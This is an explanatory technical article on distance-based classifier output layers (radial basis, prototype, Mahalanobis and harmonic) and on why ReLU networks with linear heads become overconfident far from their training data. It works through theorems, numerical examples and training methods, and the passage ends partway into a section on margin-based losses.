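# Distance-based output layers: radial basis, prototype and Mahalanobis classifiers

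## Why does an ordinary classifier grow more confident far from its training data?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. All the layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns the input x into a list of numbers called the feature vector f(x). The last layer, called the output layer or head, turns that vector into one score per class. In most classifiers this layer is linear, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of the features, with learned weights.

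A distance-based output layer stores a point in feature space for each class, called the class's centroid, and gives a class a high score when the input's features lie close to that point. The main kinds are radial basis, prototype and Mahalanobis classifiers, which differ in how they measure distance and where the centroids come from. Much of their appeal comes from a defect of the linear layer, whose scores can grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

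### From features to confidence

A linear output layer holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and computes

z_k(x) = w_k · f(x) + b_k,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing them. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probabilities add to one, and the largest of them is the classifier's confidence.

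The classifier's probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) prove that confidence can therefore approach 1 only if one logit's lead over every other grows without limit.

The simplest example has one feature t and two classes, with weights 1 and −1 and zero biases. The logits are t and −t, so for t ≥ 0 the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2t)). This is 0.5 at t = 0, 0.881 at t = 1, and about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 10, or odds of nearly 500 million to one. If all the training examples had t near 1 or −1, the input at t = 10 would be about nine units from the nearest one, yet it would get by far the most confident prediction. This happens because the formula depends only on the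 input's distance from the decision boundary at t = 0 and does not include the positions of the training examples.

### Why the logits keep growing

The example assumed a feature that grows as the input moves outward. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that something very similar happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks. In these networks, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

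The argument starts with the pattern of units that are on and off for a given input. While that pattern holds, each unit is either a weighted sum or a constant zero, so the whole network is a chain of linear steps with offsets. These steps combine into a single linear step with an offset, called an affine function, z(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are also linear steps, and max pooling keeps the function piecewise affine.

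For example, a network with one input x might have two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and a logit equal to twice the first unit minus the second. When x is below 0, only the second unit is active and the logit is x − 1. Between 0 and 1, both are active and the logit is 3x − 1. Above 1, only the first is active and the logit is 2x. The logit is therefore a function with three straight pieces, and the two outer pieces extend indefinitely.

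In higher dimensions the pieces are regions with flat sides. Each hidden unit splits the space in two, so N units allow at most 2^N on-off patterns, and the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. As α grows from zero, the points αx trace a ray from the origin through an input x. Once the ray leaves a region it can't return, because convexity would then put the stretch in between inside the region as well. The ray therefore changes region only finitely often, and from some α onward it stays in one region.

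Far from the training data, the network extends whichever piece lies at the edge, so the data have little control over its behaviour there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that fit x² on the interval from −3 to 3. More training points cut the error by almost a factor of ten by moving the existing breakpoints to better places, but the number of breakpoints barely changed. With no data beyond the interval to produce another bend, the networks continue in a straight line where x² keeps curving upward.

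### The theorem

On that last region, the logit of class k at the point αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Seen along the ray, every logit is a straight line in α with slope v_k · x. The class with the steepest slope must overtake all the others in the end, and its lead over class j is then

α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the lead over every other class grows without limit. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Each exponential therefore shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.1.

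The theorem's only condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. Two classes with identical rows would have the same slope along every ray in that region, so the probability could stay split between them however far the input moved. If all rows differ, a tie for the steepest slope can occur only along directions exactly perpendicular to some v_k − v_j. These directions have measure zero, which is why the result holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues reasonably regard the condition as very weak for a normally trained network. The theorem does not apply in an outer region where every unit in some layer outputs zero, because the logits there are constant and all rows of V are zero.

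The proof does not require the winning class to be correct or x to look like anything in particular, so it also applies to random noise. Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying uniform noise images by a growing factor and recording the smallest factor at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The factor could be small. Its median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 and 9.9 for two networks trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

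Temperature scaling does not fix this. It divides all logits by a constant T, usually chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Every slope shrinks by the same factor, so the logit with the steepest slope still outgrows the others. In the two-class example, T = 5 lowers the confidence at t = 10 to 0.982, but confidence returns to 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ by t = 50. The same scaling lowers the confidence at t = 1 to 0.599, so the remote input still gets higher confidence than the familiar one. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because these remote inputs have high confidence.

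Training can push this overconfidence farther from the data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the most confidently classified variants they could find near each one. The median factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits and to about 45 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They concluded that only changing the architecture can remove the effect, and proved that radial basis function networks, which use distances, do not have it.

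The argument also fails for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations separately for each input. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so the network can still be wrongly confident, but its confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the training set, does not guarantee such a bound.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the linear layer but replace its fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights. Far from the data, the spread of the logit then grows as fast as the logit, so with two classes the confidence levels off below 1. It can still level off above 50%, the value that would express total ignorance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*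 (2020) aims to fix this.

### How researchers measure the failure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source the classifier was not trained on. It is "near" if it resembles the training classes and "far" if it does not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten classes such as airplane and bird, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts other object photographs as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the paper found no clean division by meaning, so it grouped the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. Good results on ImageNet's "far" inputs therefore partly reflect how the groups were chosen.

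Papers on this topic often use two measures, both computed from a score that should be higher for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as one minus the confidence.

- AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- FPR at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better.

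Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class and others treat them as the negative class. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change what FPR at 95% refers to.

### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 3.1 does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues state, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. When Rashid and colleagues scaled random inputs by 10,000, standard networks failed to detect almost all of them, with a false-positive rate of 99.4% to 100% at a 95% true-positive rate. On realistic images and image-sized noise, the average rate was lower, from 10.9% for the digit classifier to 77.2% for CIFAR-100.

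Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the low-dimensional picture is misleading. Scaling up an input is an obvious way to create an outlier on a plane but an odd way to create an unfamiliar photograph. They note that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks. They attribute this to deep networks filtering for the patterns that separate their training classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of these patterns, so its feature vector tends to be short, the logits stay small and the confidence drops.

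Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the same shrinking features. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, that constant is close to the overall class frequencies, which is a cautious prediction. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

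The theorem still has some relevance to images. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on house numbers. Confidence should fall on unfamiliar images, but this drop was far too small, and the FPR at 95% was 78%. When they searched within the box, near noise images, for the inputs that raised confidence most, mean confidence reached 1.000 and AUROC fell to 0.035, much worse than guessing. Runaway logits are probably not the main cause of everyday failures, though. Pearce and colleagues estimate that confident extrapolation, together with genuine overlap between classes, lowered the AUROC of their standard networks by 4.2 points on average. They attribute a further 7.4-point loss to unfamiliar inputs whose features coincide with those of training inputs. This split is rough because it depends on how well they modelled the density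 of the features.

Some inputs, such as time, are unbounded. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to the case where only part of the input grows. The fixed part, here a brain scan, acts as an extra bias in the first layer, so the original proof covers the rest.

A ReLU classifier trained on scans and dates from the years up to 2008 had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.10 within the training period, 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on later data. This fits the theorem but does not isolate its effect, because the classifier's predictions also became much worse, which widens the gap even if confidence does not rise. The two later test sets are also small, with only 92 and 11 observations.

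### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shirt. The softmax can express aleatoric uncertainty. In the two-class example, it gives 0.5 at t = 0, which is correct if the classes overlap there. At t = 10, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the linear layer has no term for it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the division is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its features.

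Researchers often use OOD detection to test epistemic uncertainty, but a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the ideal OOD score depends only on how common an input is in the in-distribution data and in the OOD data. They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra error a classifier makes compared with the best possible one. A classifier can still label a very unusual input correctly. When they ranked fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, the ranking for OOD detection was largely different from the ranking for finding this extra error.

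## What does a distance-based output layer compute, and does its confidence fall far from the data?

A distance-based layer scores classes by how close the features are to their centroids. Whether its confidence falls as the features move away from every centroid depends on the formula that turns distances into scores. With one popular formula, the confidence rises to 1, exactly as it does in a linear layer.

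### Turning distances into scores

Let f stand for the feature vector f(x), μ_k for the centroid of class k, and K for the number of classes. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the features to centroid k is

d_k = ‖f − μ_k‖.

Researchers have built classifiers and outlier detectors on several functions of these distances.

- The softmax of negative squared distances is p_k = exp(−d_k² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j² / 2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly a class loses probability with distance. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use it with 2σ² = 1 to recognise new classes from a few examples each. Their centroid is the average feature vector of those examples.
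- The softmax of negative unsquared distances is p_k = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j). Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose it as a direct replacement for the linear layer.
- Inverse powers of distance give p_k = d_k⁻ⁿ / Σ_j d_j⁻ⁿ, with an exponent n that the designer chooses. This is the formula behind the harmonic loss, which Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, introduced.
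- The radial basis function (RBF) score is s_k = exp(−d_k² / 2σ²), with no division by a total. The scores need not add to one, and the largest of them serves as the confidence. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use a version of this score in a method called DUQ.
- The Mahalanobis score rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. With S as the covariance matrix, which records those variations, the squared distance is m_k = (f − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_k). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the negative of the smallest m_k as the confidence.

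The table shows how much the choice matters in a small example with a single feature, two classes with centroids at +1 and −1, and σ = 1 (so S = 1 as well). It gives the confidence as the feature moves outward past the centroid at +1.

| Score | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of squared distances | 0.881 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 |
| Softmax of unsquared distances | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
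| Inverse squares (n = 2) | 1 | 0.599 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| Largest RBF score | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻²¹²⁹ | 0 |
| Negative smallest squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | −81 | −9,801 | −∞ |

At f = 10 the distances to the two centroids are 9 and 11. Half the difference of their squares is (121 − 81) / 2 = 20, so the squared formula gives odds of e²⁰, nearly 500 million to one. The unsquared distances differ by 2, which gives odds of e², about 7.4 to one. Inverse squares give odds of 121 to 81. The best RBF score is exp(−81/2), which is practically zero.

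### Squared distances reproduce the linear layer

Expanding the square shows where the first formula goes wrong:

−d_k² = −‖f‖² + 2μ_k · f − ‖μ_k‖².

The term ‖f‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms, divided by 2σ², form a linear logit with weights μ_k / σ² and bias −‖μ_k‖² / 2σ². Snell and colleagues give this derivation for their own method. They still found squared distances effective, and suggest that the feature extractor can supply any nonlinearity the task needs.

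That may well be true for accuracy, but losing the ‖f‖² term matters for confidence, because that term grows fastest as the features move outward. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1 and the two biases are equal. The logits therefore equal those in the linear example, t and −t, up to a shared constant, so the two layers agree at every point.

For the general case, let the features move out along a ray f = ru, where u is a direction of length one and r grows. The lead of class k over class j is

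r(μ_k − μ_j) · u / σ² + a constant.

The predicted class is therefore the one whose centroid has the largest component in the direction u, and its confidence tends to 1 unless two centroids tie for the largest. If the feature extractor is a ReLU network, the classifier gives the same probabilities as a ReLU network with a linear output layer, so the high-confidence theorem of Hein and colleagues applies under the same condition as before.

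The conversion almost works in reverse. Setting μ_k = σ²w_k turns any linear layer into a squared-distance softmax plus a fixed offset for each class. A standard classifier therefore has centroids in this sense, but the training features need not be near them.

The equivalence also changes how to read an experiment by Baek and colleagues. They trained a linear layer and a harmonic layer on five points in the plane, each its own class, with one at the origin and the others around it. The harmonic layer drove the loss down to machine precision while the linear layer's loss stalled, which they attribute to the middle point not being linearly separable from the rest. But their linear layer has no biases, so at the origin every logit is zero and each class gets probability 0.2 whatever the weights are. Placing a centroid on each point and applying the conversion above gives weights and biases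 that classify all five correctly. The linear layer failed because it had no biases, so this example gives no reason to prefer distances.

### Gaussian classes and normalised kernels

The same cancellation occurs in a classical statistical model. Suppose the feature vector f follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within each class k, with a separate mean μ_k for each class but one shared covariance matrix S. Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities by multiplying each class's density by its overall frequency π_k and dividing by the total. The term fᵀS⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels. Lee and colleagues show that the result is a softmax over linear logits with weights S⁻¹μ_k and bias −½ μ_kᵀS⁻¹μ_k + log π_k.

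Dividing by the total therefore makes the model's class probability tend to 1 far from the data, even though every class's density tends to 0. In the example, the two RBF scores at f = 10 are 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 5.3 × 10⁻²⁷. Both are negligible, but the first is about 485 million times the second, so dividing it by their sum gives 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ again.

Dividing Gaussian kernels by their sum is an old technique for RBF networks. *Differential radial basis function network for sequence modelling* (2020) describes it as a way to make such a network less sensitive to noise, often with better generalisation, but with the loss of the network's local character. In a classifier, that local character would have lowered the scores far from the data.

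### One covariance matrix per class

If each class has its own covariance matrix S_k, the squared terms no longer cancel. Along the ray f = ru, the log density of class k is

−½ r² (uᵀ S_k⁻¹ u) + terms that grow no faster than r.

For large r the squared term dominates, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest value of uᵀS_k⁻¹u. This is the class with the largest variance along the ray when the features in all perpendicular directions are held fixed, since that variance is 1 / (uᵀS_k⁻¹u). Its lead over the other classes grows like r², faster than in a linear layer, so the confidence again tends to 1.

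When the classes have different variances, the layer can also confidently choose the class whose centroid is farther away. In the example, if the class at −1 has a variance of 4 and the class at +1 still has a variance of 1, a feature at f = +10 lies 9 standard deviations from the centroid at +1 but only 5.5 from the one at −1. Leaving out a shared constant, the log densities are −40.5 for the class at +1 and −15.8 for the class at −1, where the second figure includes a small deduction because a wider Gaussian has a lower peak. With equal class frequencies, the class at −1 wins with a confidence of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and it wins everywhere to the right of f = 3.57.

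Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, turn this behaviour to good use. They fit one mixture of Gaussians to the training data, with density g_in, and another to a large collection of unrelated images, with density g_out. They then blend the network's own prediction p_net with a uniform one:

p(k | x) = [p_net(k | x) g_in(x) + (λ/K) g_out(x)] / [g_in(x) + λ g_out(x)],

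where λ is the assumed ratio of unrelated to familiar inputs, set to 1 in their experiments. They prove that the confidence tends to 1/K far from the training data if every Gaussian in g_out is wider than every Gaussian in g_in. The wide Gaussians then win everywhere far away, and they carry no preference for any class. The result holds even if p_net comes from a ReLU network whose own confidence tends to 1.

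If both classes in the example have variance 1 again and we add a background Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 9, the confidence at f = 10 drops from 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.5. It also drops at f = 1, from 0.881 to 0.745, because the background has some density there. The predicted class never changes, since the blend adds the same amount to every class before dividing. The background must be wider than the classes, because if it were narrower, the network's own prediction would dominate again far from the data.

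### Distances without the square

For the unsquared formula, the important fact is the triangle inequality. The distances from one point to two centroids can't differ by more than the distance between the centroids:

|d_j − d_k| ≤ ‖μ_j − μ_k‖.

The difference between any two logits is therefore at most D, the largest distance between any two centroids, so with K classes the confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᴰ).

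Along a ray, d_k approaches r − μ_k · u. The r is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the probabilities converge to the softmax of the values μ_k · u. In the example these values are 1 and −1, so the larger probability converges to 0.881.

A ceiling below 1 does not guarantee that confidence falls far from the data. In the table, the confidence is the same at f = 1, exactly on a centroid, as at f = 100, which is 99 units away. In a plane, the confidence would fall if the features moved off at right angles to the line between the two centroids, because the two distances would become nearly equal, but it would not fall in every direction. The ceiling can also be very close to 1, since two centroids 20 units apart allow a confidence of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹.

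Macêdo and colleagues multiply all distances by 10 during training and remove the factor at prediction time. Keeping it would have the same effect on the ceiling as moving the centroids ten times farther apart. Their outlier score is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are nearly even. In their trained networks, unfamiliar images tended to lie at similar distances from all the centroids, and so got nearly even probabilities. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar images often produce short feature vectors, and means their good detection results do not depend on the limit at infinity.

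They dropped the square partly because a layer that uses squared distances is equivalent to a linear layer. They also found that training with squared distances was less stable and that the resulting networks detected OOD inputs less well.

The unsquared distance turns out to be a borderline case. Suppose the logit is −d_k^q for some positive power q. Far out along a ray, the lead of class k over class j is approximately

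q r^(q−1) (μ_k − μ_j) · u.

For q = 2 this grows with r, and for q = 1 it stays constant. For any q below 1 it shrinks to zero, so the probabilities become even. With q = ½, the confidence in the example is 0.579 at f = 10 and 0.525 at f = 100. A softmax therefore loses confidence in every direction only if its logits grow more slowly than distance.

### Inverse powers of distance

The harmonic formula meets this requirement. It is a softmax over the logits −n log d_k, since d_k⁻ⁿ = exp(−n log d_k). A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power. As an input moves far from all the centroids, the ratio of any two distances tends to 1, so every class's probability tends to 1/K. The confidence reaches 1 only on a centroid, where the distance is zero.

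But confidence can fall slowly. The lead of one class over another shrinks roughly like n(μ_k − μ_j) · u / r, so a large exponent n keeps confidence high over a long range. Baek and colleagues used n = 1 in their small experiments but generally recommend n of about √D, where D is the dimension of the data, because in high dimensions a point tends to lie at almost the same distance from every centroid and a small exponent would barely distinguish them. For a language model with 768 features, this rule gives n ≈ 28. With that exponent, the confidence in the two-centroid example is 0.996 at f = 10 and 0.636 at f = 100, and it comes close to 0.5 only at about f = 1,000.

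Baek and colleagues also call the harmonic loss scale-invariant. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that the probabilities stay the same if the features and the centroids grow by the same factor. Moving an input away from the data makes only the features grow, so the probabilities change.

That paper replaces the Euclidean distance in the harmonic formula with other distances. The limit is still 1/K for many of them, including the Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences along each axis) and the Mahalanobis distance with a single covariance matrix. Both obey the triangle inequality and grow without bound, so the ratios between distances tend to 1.

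Cosine distance, by contrast, depends only on the angle between the feature vector and the centroid, so the probabilities are constant along every ray from the origin. In the example, the cosine distance from any positive feature to the centroid at +1 is zero, and the confidence is 1 at both f = 0.01 and f = 1,000,000. Miller-Golub and colleagues found that cosine distance gave the best balance of accuracy and energy use on images, but a classifier that uses it loses the fall in confidence far from the data.

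### Scores without normalisation

All the probabilities described so far add to one, so such a layer can at best spread them evenly when an input is far from the data. With two classes, a confidence of 0.5 could mean that an input lies halfway between the centroids or far from both. More classes make the two cases easier to separate, because an input between two of ten centroids can get 0.5, 0.5 and eight values near zero, while a remote input gets 0.1 for each class. The layer still cannot give every class a low score at once.

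RBF scores don't have this restriction because each one depends only on the distance to its own centroid. Halfway between the centroids in the example, at f = 0, both scores are 0.607. At f = 2 they are 0.607 and 0.011, and at f = 10 both are nearly zero. The larger score reflects how near the closest class is, and its ratio to the other score reflects how clear the choice is. A detector that keeps only the largest score treats f = 0 and f = 2 alike, so it misses the ambiguity at f = 0.

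Van Amersfoort and colleagues emphasise that DUQ can reject all the classes at once. They also write that a softmax classifier can give uniform probabilities on OOD data only if it trains on extra data. That is fair for networks with linear layers, but the harmonic formula gives nearly uniform probabilities far from its centroids without extra data.

DUQ's full score is

s_k = exp(−‖W_k f − μ_k‖² / 2nσ²),

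where W_k is a learned matrix for class k and n is here the number of entries in μ_k. Dividing by n keeps the scores in a usable range. If 512 features each vary with variance 1 around a centroid, the average squared distance is 512. With σ = 1, an RBF score without the division would then be around 10⁻¹¹¹ even for a familiar input. With the division, the score at that distance is 0.607.

The matrices W_k create an exception to the rule that every score tends to 0. If W_k u = 0 for some direction u, the score of class k stays the same however far the features move along u. Van Amersfoort and colleagues include the matrices so that each class's score can depend on only some of the features. The plain formula, with one fixed width and no matrices, doesn't have this exception and is still used. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) describes an anomaly detection method whose confidence is the largest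 plain RBF score.

The Mahalanobis score falls without limit in every direction, as long as S gives every direction some variance. It comes from the same Gaussian model whose class probabilities tend to 1, but it uses the density of the nearest class without dividing by the total. Lee and colleagues note that it corresponds to the log of that density. If S has the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlations, the largest RBF score is exactly exp(−m/2), where m is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. The Mahalanobis score is easier to handle numerically, because at f = 100 it is −9,801, while standard computer arithmetic rounds the RBF score to zero.

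A Mahalanobis score means little on its own. With 512 Gaussian features, a typical familiar input scores about −512, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct centroid equals the number of features. Users therefore have to set a rejection threshold based on the scores of familiar inputs.

A detector can also combine both kinds of information. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) gives each class the rejection score d_k(1 − q_k), where q_k is the softmax of the negative distances, and rejects an input if the smallest score exceeds a threshold. In the example, with unsquared distances, the smallest score is 0 at f = 1, 1.07 at f = 10 and 11.8 at f = 100. It keeps growing because 1 − q_k levels off at 0.119 while the distance increases. With squared distances, 1 − q_k would instead shrink exponentially. The score at f = 10 would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the detector would accept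 the remote input.

### A guaranteed radius for RBF networks

Hein and colleagues prove a result for RBF networks that complements their theorem on ReLU networks. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns a network with one RBF at each training input x_l and learned weights α_kl:

z_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Here γ replaces 1/2σ², and a softmax turns the logits z_k into probabilities. This differs from dividing kernel values by their sum. As x moves away from the training data, all the kernel values tend to 0, and so do the logits. The softmax exponentiates the logits before dividing, and exp(0) = 1, so the probability of each class approaches 1/K. At f = 10 in the two-centroid example, a softmax over the two RBF scores gives 0.5, while dividing the same scores by their sum gives 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Both operations are called normalisation, so anyone relying on the result needs to check the formula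 first.

The theorem says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. No kernel value then exceeds exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most α exp(−γr²). The constant α adds up the absolute differences between the weights of two classes, for the pair of classes where this total is largest. If that bound is at most log(1 + Kε), every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. Solving for r gives the condition

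r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

For K = 10, γ = 1, α = 20 and ε = 0.01, the inner logarithm is log 1.1 = 0.0953. The ratio is about 210 and its logarithm is 5.35, so the radius is √5.35, or about 2.3. Every input at least 2.3 units from all the training inputs gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 for each of the ten classes.

The radius depends only weakly on the weights. Making α a thousand times larger raises it from 2.3 to 3.5. The kernel width has a much stronger effect, since dividing γ by 100 multiplies the radius by 10.

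This dependence limits the theorem's use for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so no two images can be more than √3072 ≈ 55 units apart. With γ = 0.001 and the other values as before, the radius is 73, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any image. A larger γ reduces the radius, but familiar test images also lie some distance from their nearest training image. If that distance exceeds the radius, the network must assign nearly uniform class probabilities to those images too, which makes its confidence useless for them.

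### From features back to inputs

Theorem 3.2 uses the distance between inputs, whereas a deep network with a distance-based output layer uses the distance between feature vectors. All the limits above are for f(x) moving away from the centroids, so they apply to an input x far from the data only if the feature extractor also maps it far from the centroids.

For a ReLU feature extractor, the earlier argument about rays shows when this happens. Far enough along a ray αx, the features equal αVx + a, where V and a now belong to the feature extractor. If Vx is not zero, the features go to infinity as α grows, and the limits hold. If Vx is zero, the features stay at a, and the confidence stays at its value there.

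That value can be the highest possible. For example, a network with one input might have the single feature f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which a ReLU unit can compute. The feature equals x when x is below 1, and equals 1 for every x above 1. With a centroid at +1, the input x = 1,000,000 gets an RBF score of exactly 1 and a Mahalanobis score of exactly 0, the maximum for each. The output layer measures the distance in feature space correctly, but the feature extractor has already mapped the distant input onto the centroid.

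Feature extractors that end in layer normalisation cause a milder problem. Their features are bounded, so f never gets very far from the centroids, which limits how far the scores can fall. A network can also map an unfamiliar image close to a centroid.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) makes the same point about a different guarantee, the robustness of nearest-centroid classifiers to small changes in the input. That guarantee holds only in the space that contains the centroids, so putting a deep network before them loses it. Moving the centroids back to the input space restores the guarantee but usually makes the classifier inaccurate, because the Euclidean distance between two images is only weakly related to whether they show the same kind of object.

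Meinke and Hein avoid this problem by using an ordinary deep network to choose the class. They apply Gaussian mixtures directly to the input, only to measure how unusual it is. Even for that purpose, they rescale each direction by its variance in the training data instead of using plain Euclidean distance between images.

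## How is a deep network trained with a radial basis output layer?

An RBF score falls towards zero as the features move away from every centroid, but this only helps if the features of familiar inputs lie close to the right centroid. A deep network has to learn the features and the centroids at the same time. Early attempts had enough trouble with this that researchers switched to the softmax.

### Fixed centres and fixed codes

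David Broomhead and David Lowe proposed radial basis function (RBF) networks in 1988 as a way to fit a smooth function through data points. One layer measures how close the input lies to each of a set of centres, and the output is a weighted sum of those values. In 1989, John Moody and Christian Darken published a fast way to train these networks in stages. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training procedure. A clustering method such as k-means first groups the training inputs and puts a centre in the middle of each group. The distances from each centre to the inputs in its group then set the widths, and linear or logistic regression finds the output weights.

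The recipe relies on fixed inputs. In a deep network, the RBF layer receives features that change at every training step, so centres from k-means would soon be out of date.

LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten characters that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, could avoid this by using fixed centroids. Each centroid was a picture of its character, 7 pixels wide and 12 high, with every pixel either +1 or −1. The network's 84 features, one for each pixel, had to reproduce the picture. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes two ways of training LeNet-5. With fixed centroids, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) was the squared distance to the correct centroid.

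The features came from units with a scaled tanh function, which flattens out at about ±1.716. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and the gradient is almost zero where the curve is flat. LeCun and colleagues therefore chose the scale so that the curve bends most at +1 and −1.

The second method also trained the centroids. Squared distance alone would then allow a useless solution, in which every input has the same feature vector and every centroid sits on it. The loss would be zero, but the network could not tell any two classes apart. The second loss therefore has an extra term:

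L = d_y² + log(exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j²)),

where y is the correct class and λ is a positive constant. Habib Zadeh and colleagues show that this equals −log p_y for the probabilities

p_k = exp(−d_k²) / (exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j²)).

This is a softmax of squared distances with a constant added to the denominator, which acts as a class for "none of the above". Far from the data, a plain softmax of squared distances gives one class a probability near 1, but with the constant, the extra class gets nearly all the probability. With centroids at +1 and −1 and λ = 4, the class at +1 gets a probability of 0.965 at f = 1 but only about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at f = 10.

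Patrice Simard and colleagues later replaced the RBF layer with a softmax and reported slightly better accuracy and faster training. As far as Habib Zadeh and colleagues know, the RBF output layer then disappeared from deep learning. They think one main reason was that the softmax needed none of LeNet-5's tricks, which its designers had tuned for handwritten digits.

van Amersfoort and colleagues name two obstacles, saturating gradients and unstable centroids. In LeNet-5 the saturation must have come mainly from the tanh units, because both of its losses stay steep when an example lies far from its centroid. The instability arises when training updates features and centroids together, since each step relies on positions that the same step changes.

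### A margin between the classes

Habib Zadeh and colleagues brought the RBF layer back with ReLU units in place of tanh and a new loss. Their distance for class k is

D_k = ‖A_kᵀ f + b_k‖ₚᵖ,

where training sets the matrix A_k and the vector b_k. The exponent p is 1 for a sum of absolute values and 2 for a sum of squares. With p = 2, this is a squared distance to a centroid after a linear rescaling, much like a Mahalanobis distance with its own matrix for each class.

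The loss comes from metric learning, which trains networks to put similar examples close together. For one example it is

L = D_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − D_j).

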